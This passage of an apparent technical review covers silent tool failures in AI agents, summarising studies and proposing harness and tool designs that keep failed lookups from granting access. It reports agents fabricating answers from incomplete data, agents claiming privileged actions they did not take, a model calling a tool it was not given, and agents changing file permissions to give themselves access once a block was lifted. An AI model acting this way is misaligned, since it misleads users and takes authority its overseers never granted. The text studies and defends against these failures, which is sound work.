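The software between an agent and the original data can also make a result incomplete. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biological databases through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Their agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases and traced all but three to their origin.

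| Where the failure began | Example |
|---|---|
| The database | A search for a molecule also returns a chemically modified form of it |
| The API | The organism field for one model of a cell's metabolism is null, though the database's website shows the organism elsewhere |
| The wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent | The wrapper drops a genome's identifiers in other databases |
| The agent | The agent reads a logarithmic measure of statistical significance as a general confidence score |

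The API accounted for 52 of the failures and the wrapper for 25. Agent misreadings were uncommon. The null in the second row is another semipredicate problem, because the agent cannot tell whether the organism is unknown or the API failed to supply it.

These numbers do not measure how common silent failures are, because each test case targeted a possible fault that a language model had already identified from the documentation. Two of the researchers checked the outcomes by hand. The distinction between API and wrapper is also less clear than the counts suggest. For example, one item listed as a missing wrapper is an analysis tool that the API itself does not offer.

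The audit suggests that a better model would have prevented few of these failures, because most of the information was lost before the agent received anything. However, the audit included no comparison with fault-free tools, and the researchers observed only informally that the agent generally reported loud errors but often did not report silent ones.

### Incomplete data and false answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had more control because they injected the faults themselves and knew the correct answers. They ran 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. The agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows selected results from 2,100 runs with a fault.

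| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Reported a problem or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted result | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. DeepSeek-V4 gave the fewest false answers (5.5% across all faults), but its rate was 27.2% in runs with an incomplete result.

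Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents usually accept faulty data when they first encounter it, because in 554 of 609 runs with incomplete or corrupted data (91%), the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. This figure probably overstates the problem. An agent may notice a fault and turn to another source instead of repeating the call, and in some of the 554 runs the agent did repeat it once. In some of the 554 runs, the fault also changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row to begin with. Only 27.8% of the 554 runs ended in a false answer.

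A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only the result returned. The agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a clear refusal. The empty result, which is the closest of the three to a failure value, led to false answers only slightly more often than the refusal.

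The researchers also added a Monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent and can tell it to reconsider. Before the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether the figures appear in the tools' output and recalculates simple totals. The Monitor then checks whether the answer still addresses the question. With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

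It helped least with incomplete results, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor starts after an error has appeared, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs of this kind. Recalculating the total would not have helped with the sales table either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. An instruction never to make up data reduced false answers after explicit errors, but not after incomplete results.

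In one part of the study, the operating system refused agents access to certain files, and the harness normally stopped them from changing the files' permissions. After the researchers removed that block, correct answers on 24 tasks with such files rose from 9.7% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V4, the more capable agent, but only from 0% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Kaynar and colleagues count this as successful recovery, which is fair in a test where the permission was an obstacle to work around. On a real system, somebody may have set the permission on purpose, and an agent that responds to a refusal by giving itself access has gained authority because a call failed.

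### Warning the agent or withholding the value

If the data show no sign of a fault, evidence of one has to come from elsewhere. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a system in which the harness makes extra queries and determines what the agent may use.

The first experiment tested how 15 public research APIs handled requests containing plausible mistakes. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count as a success. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Some APIs also ignored a mistyped filter value or returned fewer records per page than requested. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways.

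SilentGuard tests counts with a simple identity. Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality check. Write N for the number of records the API reports for a set of conditions. Then:

N(tumour, passed) + N(tumour, not passed) = N(tumour)

90 + 30 = 120

If the API ignores the quality condition, it reports 120 for all three queries. Since 120 + 120 is not 120, at least one count must be wrong. The harness makes the second and third queries itself and repeats a failed test once. If the test fails again, the harness removes the count from the result before the model reads it. It also rejects any final answer whose count has not passed the test.

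The identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not. A sample with no recorded quality status might meet neither "passed" nor "not passed", as with NULL in SQL, and the harness would then reject a correct count. The harness can also miss a fault that affects all three queries consistently. On three live APIs that ignore mistyped filter values, SilentGuard's checks flagged all 15 queries with a typing error and none of the 15 correct ones.

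The main experiment used 36 tasks, each of which required finding how many of 400 records met a given set of two or three conditions. Seven open models ran every task twice with each of six faults and twice without a fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
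| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone made almost no difference, even though many agents mentioned it in their answers. Allowing agents to give no number helped a great deal, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, no model exceeded 4%.

Dip and colleagues also had a language model judge each result. Given the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. When its verdict was only advice, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. When the harness blocked flagged results, wrong answers fell to 6.1%. Without the extra queries, blocking still left 70.8% wrong, so blocking needs a judge with enough evidence to identify faults.

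This line of research goes back at least to *Tools Fail* (2024), by Sun, Min and colleagues. According to Dip and colleagues, the paper showed that agents miss silent tool errors and that a warning with a checklist helps with simple errors. A similar general checklist did little against the harder faults in the SilentGuard tests, where 72.3% of answers were still wrong.

Newer commercial models had the same problem. Without a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 89.4%, 62.3% and 59.0% of runs with a fault. A warning reduced this to 11.3% for Sol, but Terra was still wrong in 53.9% of runs and Luna in 63.2%. With SilentGuard, none of the three exceeded 1.4%. The researchers ran these tests on the internal platform of Genentech, the biotechnology company where they worked, and are not allowed to release the logs.

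The SilentGuard harness avoids wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. With a fault present, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the harness also withheld some correct counts. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. Withholding answers is a real drawback for a user who wants a number, but when a call would grant access, no answer is usually better than a wrong one.

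The count identity contributed little to SilentGuard's results on real APIs. When agents received documentation with one wrong filter name, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler check, which rejects any parameter missing from the API's published list, cut them to 21.0% on its own. That may be the only check available for a lookup like `find_account`. Of 16 operations that fetch a record by its identifier, only five allowed one of SilentGuard's exact checks. A failed lookup that returned 0 would usually go undetected, because the parameter's name is correct and there is no total to test.

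Retrying is a poor general substitute. Making every call twice worked better than SilentGuard on faults that disappeared after one call, but it left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault persisted. It also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times with SilentGuard.

### Wrong identifiers and undocumented privileges

The studies so far mostly grade the agent's final answer, but authority depends on the arguments the agent passes to a tool. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied those arguments in four older models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. They collected 600 tasks that each model had completed, made 15 kinds of change to the user's request, the tool's documentation or the tool's results, and compared the new arguments with the original ones.

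In one of their examples, a user asks for details of the first suggestion in a list. The agent takes the wrong identifier from the list, and the next call fails. In another, a user wants the first three articles on dark matter, and the model fills the field for article identifiers with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The service rejects the numbers as wrongly formatted. The model writes that it will correct the list, sends the same numbers again and then stops trying. A service that identified its records by small whole numbers might have accepted them, and might have treated 0 as a special value.

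Removing a detail from the user's request had the largest effect. When the first detail was missing, the models used values that did not fit the task in 42% to 58% of cases, so an agent that lacks a value often supplies one itself.

Changes to tool results mattered less. When the researchers added a prefix to identifiers in the results, between 1% and 20% of cases had unsuitable values, depending on the model. But for GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure stayed close to 19% however they changed the results. Some of that 19% may be ordinary variation between runs, but the main results don't include a repeat run with no changes, which would show how much.

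*HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026) tests whether agents add privileged arguments that a tool's documentation does not mention. For example, the documentation for a tool that runs code might list only one parameter, the code itself, while the imaginary server also accepts an option to turn off the sandbox. The user then asks for something that would need the hidden option. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with six tools, four phrasings of the request and two system prompts, for a total of 768 cases.

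The agents submitted a hidden privileged parameter in six cases (0.78%), all involving Llama-3.1-8B or one of two Qwen2.5 models. The average rate fell from 0.93% to 0.60% with a stricter system prompt, but with so few cases this is weak evidence that the prompt helped.

In 65.95% of cases, the agent's text claimed or implied privileged behaviour, such as running code outside the sandbox, usually without a matching parameter in the call. This is more a problem of honesty than of access, because a server acts on the arguments, not on the agent's description of them. Some requests explicitly asked for privileged behaviour, so an agent that repeated the request could be counted as making such a claim. The tools had no working server behind them, and each combination ran only once.

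The six cases are some evidence that agents rarely guess a hidden privileged option. They are much less reassuring about reserved values such as the pay office's 0, because a tool's description normally explains these values so that agents can use them.

### The experiment that is missing

A researcher could measure the hazard itself with the two pay-office tools. The agent would receive requests to share documents with named people, half of the names would be misspelt, and the experiment would vary two things:

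| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| What `find_account` returns for an unknown name | A bare number; null; an error message in words |
| What `share_file` does with that number or null | Treats it as "everyone", as its description explains; treats it as "everyone" without explaining this; rejects it |

This gives nine combinations. For each, the researcher would count how often the agent passes on the failure value, chooses "everyone" on its own, picks a person with a similar name, or asks the user. The researcher should separately measure how many people gain access by mistake, because sharing a file with 4,000 people is worse than sharing it with one wrong colleague.

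An agent can make the same call by copying the number from a failed lookup or by inventing it, so the number should be arbitrary, such as 90417, and change with every run. If the agent passes 90417 when the description of `share_file` doesn't mention it, the agent must have copied it from the failed lookup. If the lookup reports failure in words instead and the agent still passes 90417, it must have taken the number from the description.

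These experiments need two controls. Trials with correctly spelt names measure how often the agent makes mistakes when nothing has failed. Trials with genuine requests to share with everyone test whether a cautious agent or a strict harness also blocks legitimate work. The office's old one-line program is the baseline, because it passes on the failure value every time.

The rate may be low, so the experiment has to be large. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% would therefore take about 300 runs with misspelt names for each combination, or 2,700 for each model. Cost should not be an obstacle, since Li and colleagues spent less than $8 on their whole series of tests.

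Existing results support conflicting predictions. Agents in the SilentGuard tests often repeated a number after a warning, which suggests that many would pass on a bare 0. But in the study by Woo and colleagues, most models stopped after the tool described a permanent error in words. The form of the failure value would probably matter more than the choice of model, but the experiment is needed to establish that.

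It would also need newer models. The most recent agents named in these studies are the three GPT-5.6 models, and none reports results by name for the leading models of late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, one of those leading models, appears in the study by Kaynar and colleagues only as the grader of other models' answers.

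## Designing tools so that a failure grants nothing

A failure value is harmless if the next call rejects it, gives it no unintended authority or never receives it. A lookup can report failure in a form that no other tool accepts, a tool can avoid using an account number to mean "everyone", and a harness can block any identifier that did not come from a successful call. An AI agent needs several of these defences, because a model can write a dangerous value that no tool returned. In tests, systems that track where arguments came from stopped most attacks but also blocked some legitimate work.

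| Condition | Designs that remove it |
|---|---|
| The next call accepts the failure value | Result types, separate error fields, a separate operation for "everyone", typed and random identifiers, capabilities |
| The value carries authority that nobody intended | No privileged zero, defaults that grant nothing |
| The value reaches the next call | Checks in the harness, including a record of issued identifiers |

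### Keeping failures out of the identifier

The nix library lets programs written in Rust, a language with a strict type checker, make Unix system calls. Its `fork()` function returns a result type instead of a single number. If the call succeeds, the result is either `Child`, which contains nothing, or `Parent`, which contains the child's process number.

The bug that made the supervisor kill every process would be hard to write here. Code that passed the whole result of `fork()` to `kill()` would not compile. To get the process number, the programmer has to write code for each outcome or call the shortcut `expect`, which stops the program with a message if `fork()` failed. Either way, the program does not store -1 as a worker's process number.

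Unix still returns -1, so nix has to convert it. Fuchsia's *ErrnoSentinel* documentation page shows that nix defines the value that means failure once for each return type, such as a 32-bit integer, so programmers who use nix don't have to remember it. But the conversion protects only numbers that come from `fork()`. A program that read -1 from a damaged file and passed it to `kill()` would still signal every process.

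An agent's tool returns its results as data, so no compiler checks how the agent uses them. The tool can still keep errors and identifiers in separate fields, and after a failure it should omit the identifier rather than set it to 0 or null. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that writes a signed receipt for every tool call, with separate fields for whether the tool ran, whether it succeeded and what error occurred. The software has no function for signing a model's own prose, so a model cannot produce a valid receipt by claiming that a lookup worked.

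### Keeping special meanings out of the identifier

If sharing with everyone has its own tool, `share_file` doesn't need a reserved value for "everyone". The harness can also apply a stricter rule to the separate tool, such as asking the user first, or withhold it from agents that never need it.

Leaving a tool off the model's list prevents its use only if the harness rejects calls to unlisted tools. Czapla (2026), in *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem*, reports that Claude 4.5 called a function it had not been given, and that the call ran because the harness looked for the name among all the functions in the user's session. Czapla suggests that model suppliers replace an unlisted name with an empty string and let the harness handle the error. That should be safe as long as no function has an empty name, but it still puts a failure value where an identifier belongs, so an explicit refusal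 would be better.

Splitting tools creates more of them, which can exceed an API's limits or slow it down. In February 2026, Czapla found that Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's strict mode accepted at most 20 strict tools, and that even 15 took about a minute to prepare. A designer with many tools should therefore split off the operations that reach the most people or data.

Identifiers can also show what kind of object they refer to. If every account identifier starts with `acct_` and every file identifier with `file_`, a tool can refuse a file identifier where it needs an account. In a new system, 0 and -1 should belong to nobody, and every tool should refuse them.

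Random identifiers add more protection, because an error code is unlikely to match one. According to *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), services that agents use identify records in several ways, including counters for tickets, timestamps for messages and partly random strings. Counters are the riskiest. A company that numbers its accounts from 1 may well have an account 404, so a lookup that mistakenly returns the web error code 404 as its result could point to a real account.

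Suppose instead that each of the organisation's 4,000 accounts has an identifier made of 128 random bits. The chance that an unrelated value of the same length matches one of them is:

4,000 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 1 in 10³⁵

A model can't usefully guess such an identifier either. It has to copy 32 characters exactly, but a copying mistake would almost certainly produce an error rather than another person's account. The main drawback is that people can't easily read these identifiers aloud or remember them.

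### Capabilities

Capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, work only if nobody can forge them. A program gets an object capability, which includes permission to use the object, by creating the object or receiving the capability from something that already has it, and cannot get one by writing down a number.

Suppose that, instead of the number 5127, `find_account` returned a capability to share files with Anne Thomson. A search for "Anne Thompson" would return an error and no capability, so the program would have nothing that `share_file` accepts. Sharing with everyone would require a separate capability, which the pay office's program would have only if somebody had granted it.

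A programming language can enforce this inside a program, but a model handles only text. A capability for an agent therefore has to be text that nobody can guess or counterfeit. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses digitally signed tokens. Each token names the agent, session, action and resource. A gateway in front of the tools checks these details, along with the signature, expiry time and remaining uses, before it passes on a call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate a token to a helper, but the helper's version can't last longer or allow more calls than the original.

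AgentCap's tokens are broader than the capability in the pay-office example. The money token covers transfers in general, and a separate check determines whether the recipient is acceptable. To get the money token, an agent must already hold a token for reading the account balance. That token shows that the agent had permission to read the balance, not that the read succeeded. A token that names one person and can be issued only by a successful lookup would protect better against failed lookups.

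Capabilities don't help if a program holds one for "everyone" and falls back on it when a lookup fails. Someone could also copy a token from a log, so it makes sense to tie each token to one agent and session, as AgentCap does.

### Refusing bad values before the tool runs

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. An agent has one between the model and its tools, where the harness can check every argument with deterministic rules.

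*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three common pieces of agent software: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks the arguments against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails, unless a developer adds that step.

Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, each restricted argument has a permitted value and any payment is within a limit. It also refuses the call if an error occurs during the check, as a hook that fails closed would. For the pay office, the permitted values would be the 4,000 account numbers, so ScopeGate would refuse 0 but accept the wrong colleague's number.

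An early version of ScopeGate mishandled NaN ("not a number"), the failure value that many languages return for a calculation with no valid answer, such as 0 divided by 0. Every size comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses payments above 1,000 lets NaN through. The corrected rule allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between 0 and the limit. After the fix, ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and allowed all ten legitimate calls, though this is a small sample.

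When the check can't determine what the caller wanted, a safe default is to grant nothing, for example by keeping a file private, rather than to substitute another account.

A sandbox can limit the harm when a bad value gets through. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small sandbox around each sensitive operation, such as writing a file, with limits set separately for each request. Such a limit could have confined Steam's delete command to Steam's own folder, but not if the script had taken the limit from the same empty variable as the path.

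### Accepting only identifiers that a successful call issued

A list of permitted accounts can't show whether the agent found the right one. A harness can do more by recording which identifiers successful calls have returned and refusing all others. It works like this:

1. When a tool returns, the harness checks the error flag and the output schema. If the call failed or the result doesn't fit the schema, the harness records nothing.
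2. If the call succeeded, the harness copies the identifiers into a record that the model can't edit. It takes them only from the fields that the schema marks as identifiers.
3. Beside each identifier, the harness stores its type, the session, and the call and arguments that produced it.
4. When the user picks a file or a person on the screen, the harness records that identifier too.
5. When the model proposes a call, the harness looks up every identifier in its arguments. The value and the type both have to match an entry from the same session.
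6. If one doesn't match, the harness refuses the call and gives the model an error that names the lookup it needs to make.
7. If all of them match, the harness runs the tool, which still checks the user's permissions.

After the search for Anne Thompson fails, the record contains the pay review but no account. If the model then passes 0, null, the error text or a made-up number, the harness refuses it.

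Searching the conversation for the value isn't enough, because the failed lookup's 0 appears there, and so does the badge number when an error message contains only the missing key. Documentation can also make a bad value look legitimate. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) proposes a guard that looks for evidence for each argument in the user's request, the tool's documentation and the history. If the documentation defines 0 as everyone, a guard like this could accept 0 as well supported.

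The record is reliable only if something recognises the failure. If the old `find_account` returns 0 with no error flag, the harness will record 0 as an account issued by a successful call, so a developer has to wrap or repair the tool first.

### Systems that track where arguments came from

Several research systems already check where arguments come from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, argues that a record should link each argument to its source, to the tool's result and to whatever later uses that result.

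Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe PACT, which gives every argument a role. For instance, a web page may supply the text of an email but not its recipient. PACT also tracks a value's sources when later tools summarise or reformat it. In a controlled test, PACT blocked 100% of attacks with this tracking and 80% without it. AgentCap similarly refuses a protected argument if its only source is untrusted content.

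Both systems ran on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Its attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read.

| System and model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |
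| PACT, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0% | Down 13.4 points |
| PACT, Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7% | 0% | Down 4.1 points |

The two systems' figures are not directly comparable because the models and test settings differed. With PACT, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed about 45 of 97 ordinary tasks instead of 58. Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures with AgentCap came from arguments or fields that the policy had not labelled.

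These tests show the overhead of such checks, but not how well the checks stop failure values, because the attacks used planted instructions rather than failed lookups. Both systems mainly check whether a source is trustworthy, so they could accept a 0 that a trustworthy source, such as a company's own directory, returns for an unknown name.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. Each of AgentCap's steps took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and 99% of PACT's checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. Labelling is harder to get right. When PACT assigned labels automatically for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right. For a week-long trial with 15 tools, someone spent 75 minutes setting up the labels, and PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls.

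### Legitimate uses that the check would block

A harness that accepts only identifiers from the current session would refuse several ordinary requests:

- A clerk types an account number from memory.
- An email or a spreadsheet contains the number of the record to change.
- An agent saved an identifier last week and needs it today.
- Another agent found the identifier and passed it on.
- A tool's schema supplies a default that the user never mentioned.

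PACT accepts an exact match with the user's own words, which covers the first case. This is risky with small numbers, because "send review 0" would make 0 look like something the user had supplied. For the other identifiers, the harness could offer a read-only tool that takes an identifier from outside, checks that the object exists, and enters the identifier in the record. The tool should show the user whose account it is, since the identifier may have come from an attacker's email. The check can skip fixed defaults that don't select a person or object.

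PACT's default rules might even block a correct call by the pay office. They treat an account number as a destination, which must come from a source at least as trusted as the user, and they rank an ordinary tool's result below the user. The clerk typed a name and the account number came from the directory, so the developer would have to mark the directory as trusted or add an exception.

A rule that blocks every argument value with no match in the history or the schema would also block correct values. In one set of financial tasks in *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 45% of these unmatched values were correct. That is not a natural rate, because the researchers had put an error into half of the calls.

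The same study is a good reason not to give this check to another language model. Ma and colleagues tested models that judge whether an argument is right. In one example, the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of a search result. The correct vehicle number came later in the result, and all four judges rejected it. A harness should therefore record identifiers before it shortens a result for the model.

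Three of the four judges also accepted many wrong arguments, between 28 and 49 of 59, when the researchers added excerpts from the history that contained a wrong value. The fourth judge, the largest model, accepted only two. A judge that saw 0 in an earlier result might likewise accept 0 as an argument.

Identifiers can also go out of date during a session, for example when somebody leaves and the company closes their account. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that can store an argument as a reference to a particular version of an object and compare it with current values.

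A strict harness can also restrict an agent too much. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal, and under its default settings three refusals in a row remove all the agent's authority. If an agent passed on the failure values from three misspelt names, it could do nothing more for the clerk.

### The pay office's tools, redesigned

These are the original tools in simplified form:

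```
find_account
  input    name      text
  output   account   whole number; 0 if the name is unknown

share_file
  input    file      text
           account   whole number; 0 means everyone
  output   shared    true or false
```

The new version has three tools:

```
find_account
  input    name      text
  success  account   "acct_" and 32 random hexadecimal digits
           name      text
           team      text
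  failure  isError   true
           reason    "not_found", "several_matches" or "unavailable"
           (no account field)

share_file_with_person
  input    file      "file_" and 32 random hexadecimal digits
           account   "acct_" and 32 random hexadecimal digits
           (both required; null not accepted)
  success  added     name of the person who gained access
  failure  isError   true
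           reason    text

share_file_with_everyone
  input    file      "file_" and 32 random hexadecimal digits
  success  added     number of people who gained access
  failure  isError   true
           reason    text
```

The harness always asks the clerk before it runs `share_file_with_everyone`. Before it shares a file with one person, it compares the name in its record with the names the clerk typed. If none matches exactly, it asks the clerk before sharing.

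The second rule avoids unnecessary questions, so a clerk who spells the name correctly sees none. Adam and colleagues warn that people who must approve every call suffer from alert fatigue.

If the clerk types "Anne Thompson" again, `find_account` returns an error with the reason "not_found". The agent should now ask about the spelling. If it does something else, these are the results:

| What the agent does | With the old tools | With the new tools |
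|---|---|---|
| Passes on the failed result | 4,000 people can read the pay review | The sharing tool refuses, because an error is not an account |
| Writes 0 | 4,000 people can read it | The sharing tool refuses |
| Decides to share with everyone | 4,000 people can read it | The clerk sees a question about 4,000 people and can cancel |
| Uses an account it found earlier for a different person | That person can read it | The clerk sees that person's name and can cancel |
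| Looks up "Anne Thomson" without asking | Anne Thomson can read it | The clerk sees the corrected name and can confirm it |

The last row shows why the harness should ask even when the agent has guessed correctly, because a lookup of the wrong person would also succeed.

A clerk's approval should apply only to the call shown on the screen. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that ties each approval to one exact call and one state of the data, and lets the agent use that approval only once. An agent with approval to share a lunch menu then can't use it to share a pay review.

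### A test for collisions

A developer can look for collisions by passing every failure value to every tool that accepts an identifier. The test should run on a disposable copy of the system with fake data, because any collision it triggers will damage the system it runs on.

1. Make each tool fail in every way it can, such as with an unknown name, a refused permission, a timeout and a service that is down. Save exactly what comes back, including error messages and anything left in output variables.
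2. Add the starting values and placeholders that the programs use, along with 0, -1, null, an empty string, an empty list, NaN and a missing argument.
3. List every argument that accepts an identifier, including optional filters.
4. Record who can read and change each object in the test system.
5. Pass each value to each of these arguments, with valid values for the others. Restore the system after every call.
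6. Compare the permissions and data with the record from step 4, and count the objects that the call returned. Don't rely on the tool's own report of success.
7. Treat the call as safe only if the tool refused it and nothing changed. If a search returned an empty list, check what the next program does with it.
8. Make a few valid calls as well, because a tool that refuses everything would pass the other steps.

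The old `share_file` fails the test as soon as it receives 0, because the comparison shows 4,000 new permissions. The new tools reject every value on the list.

The test needs fewer calls than there are tool combinations, because many lookups return the same failure values. If 30 lookups produce ten different failure values, and each of 40 actions takes one identifier, 400 calls are enough. The developer should repeat the test whenever a tool changes, since a new release can change what an existing number means.

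If an error message contains a real identifier only for certain inputs, the test will miss it. The test will also miss a result that looks successful, such as an unfiltered list of customers.

### Old tools, plain text and plausible guesses

Most developers can't redesign the systems their tools use, so they have to wrap the old interface, as nix does with Unix, and make sure no program bypasses the wrapper. A wrapper can't restore information that the old call lost. For example, a wrapper around C's `atoi` has to examine the text before converting it, because a result of 0 doesn't show whether the text was a number.

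Types stop protecting an identifier once it becomes text for the model, so the harness has to check the identifier again when the model returns it, even if the model's provider enforces the schemas. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models requests designed to provoke invalid calls. The models called nonexistent tools three times when the provider's software enforced the schemas and 34 times when the prompt only described the tools. A simple check of names and arguments against the list of tools can catch such calls.

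No schema can catch a well-formed call with the wrong meaning. Iyer points out that when an agent chooses the wrong tool but writes arguments the tool accepts, the call looks exactly like a correct one. The same is true when the agent chooses the wrong person's account. Random identifiers stop a model from guessing an account number, but it can still guess a name and use it to look up an account. The harness can show the clerk whose account the agent has chosen, but the clerk has to notice if it is the wrong one.
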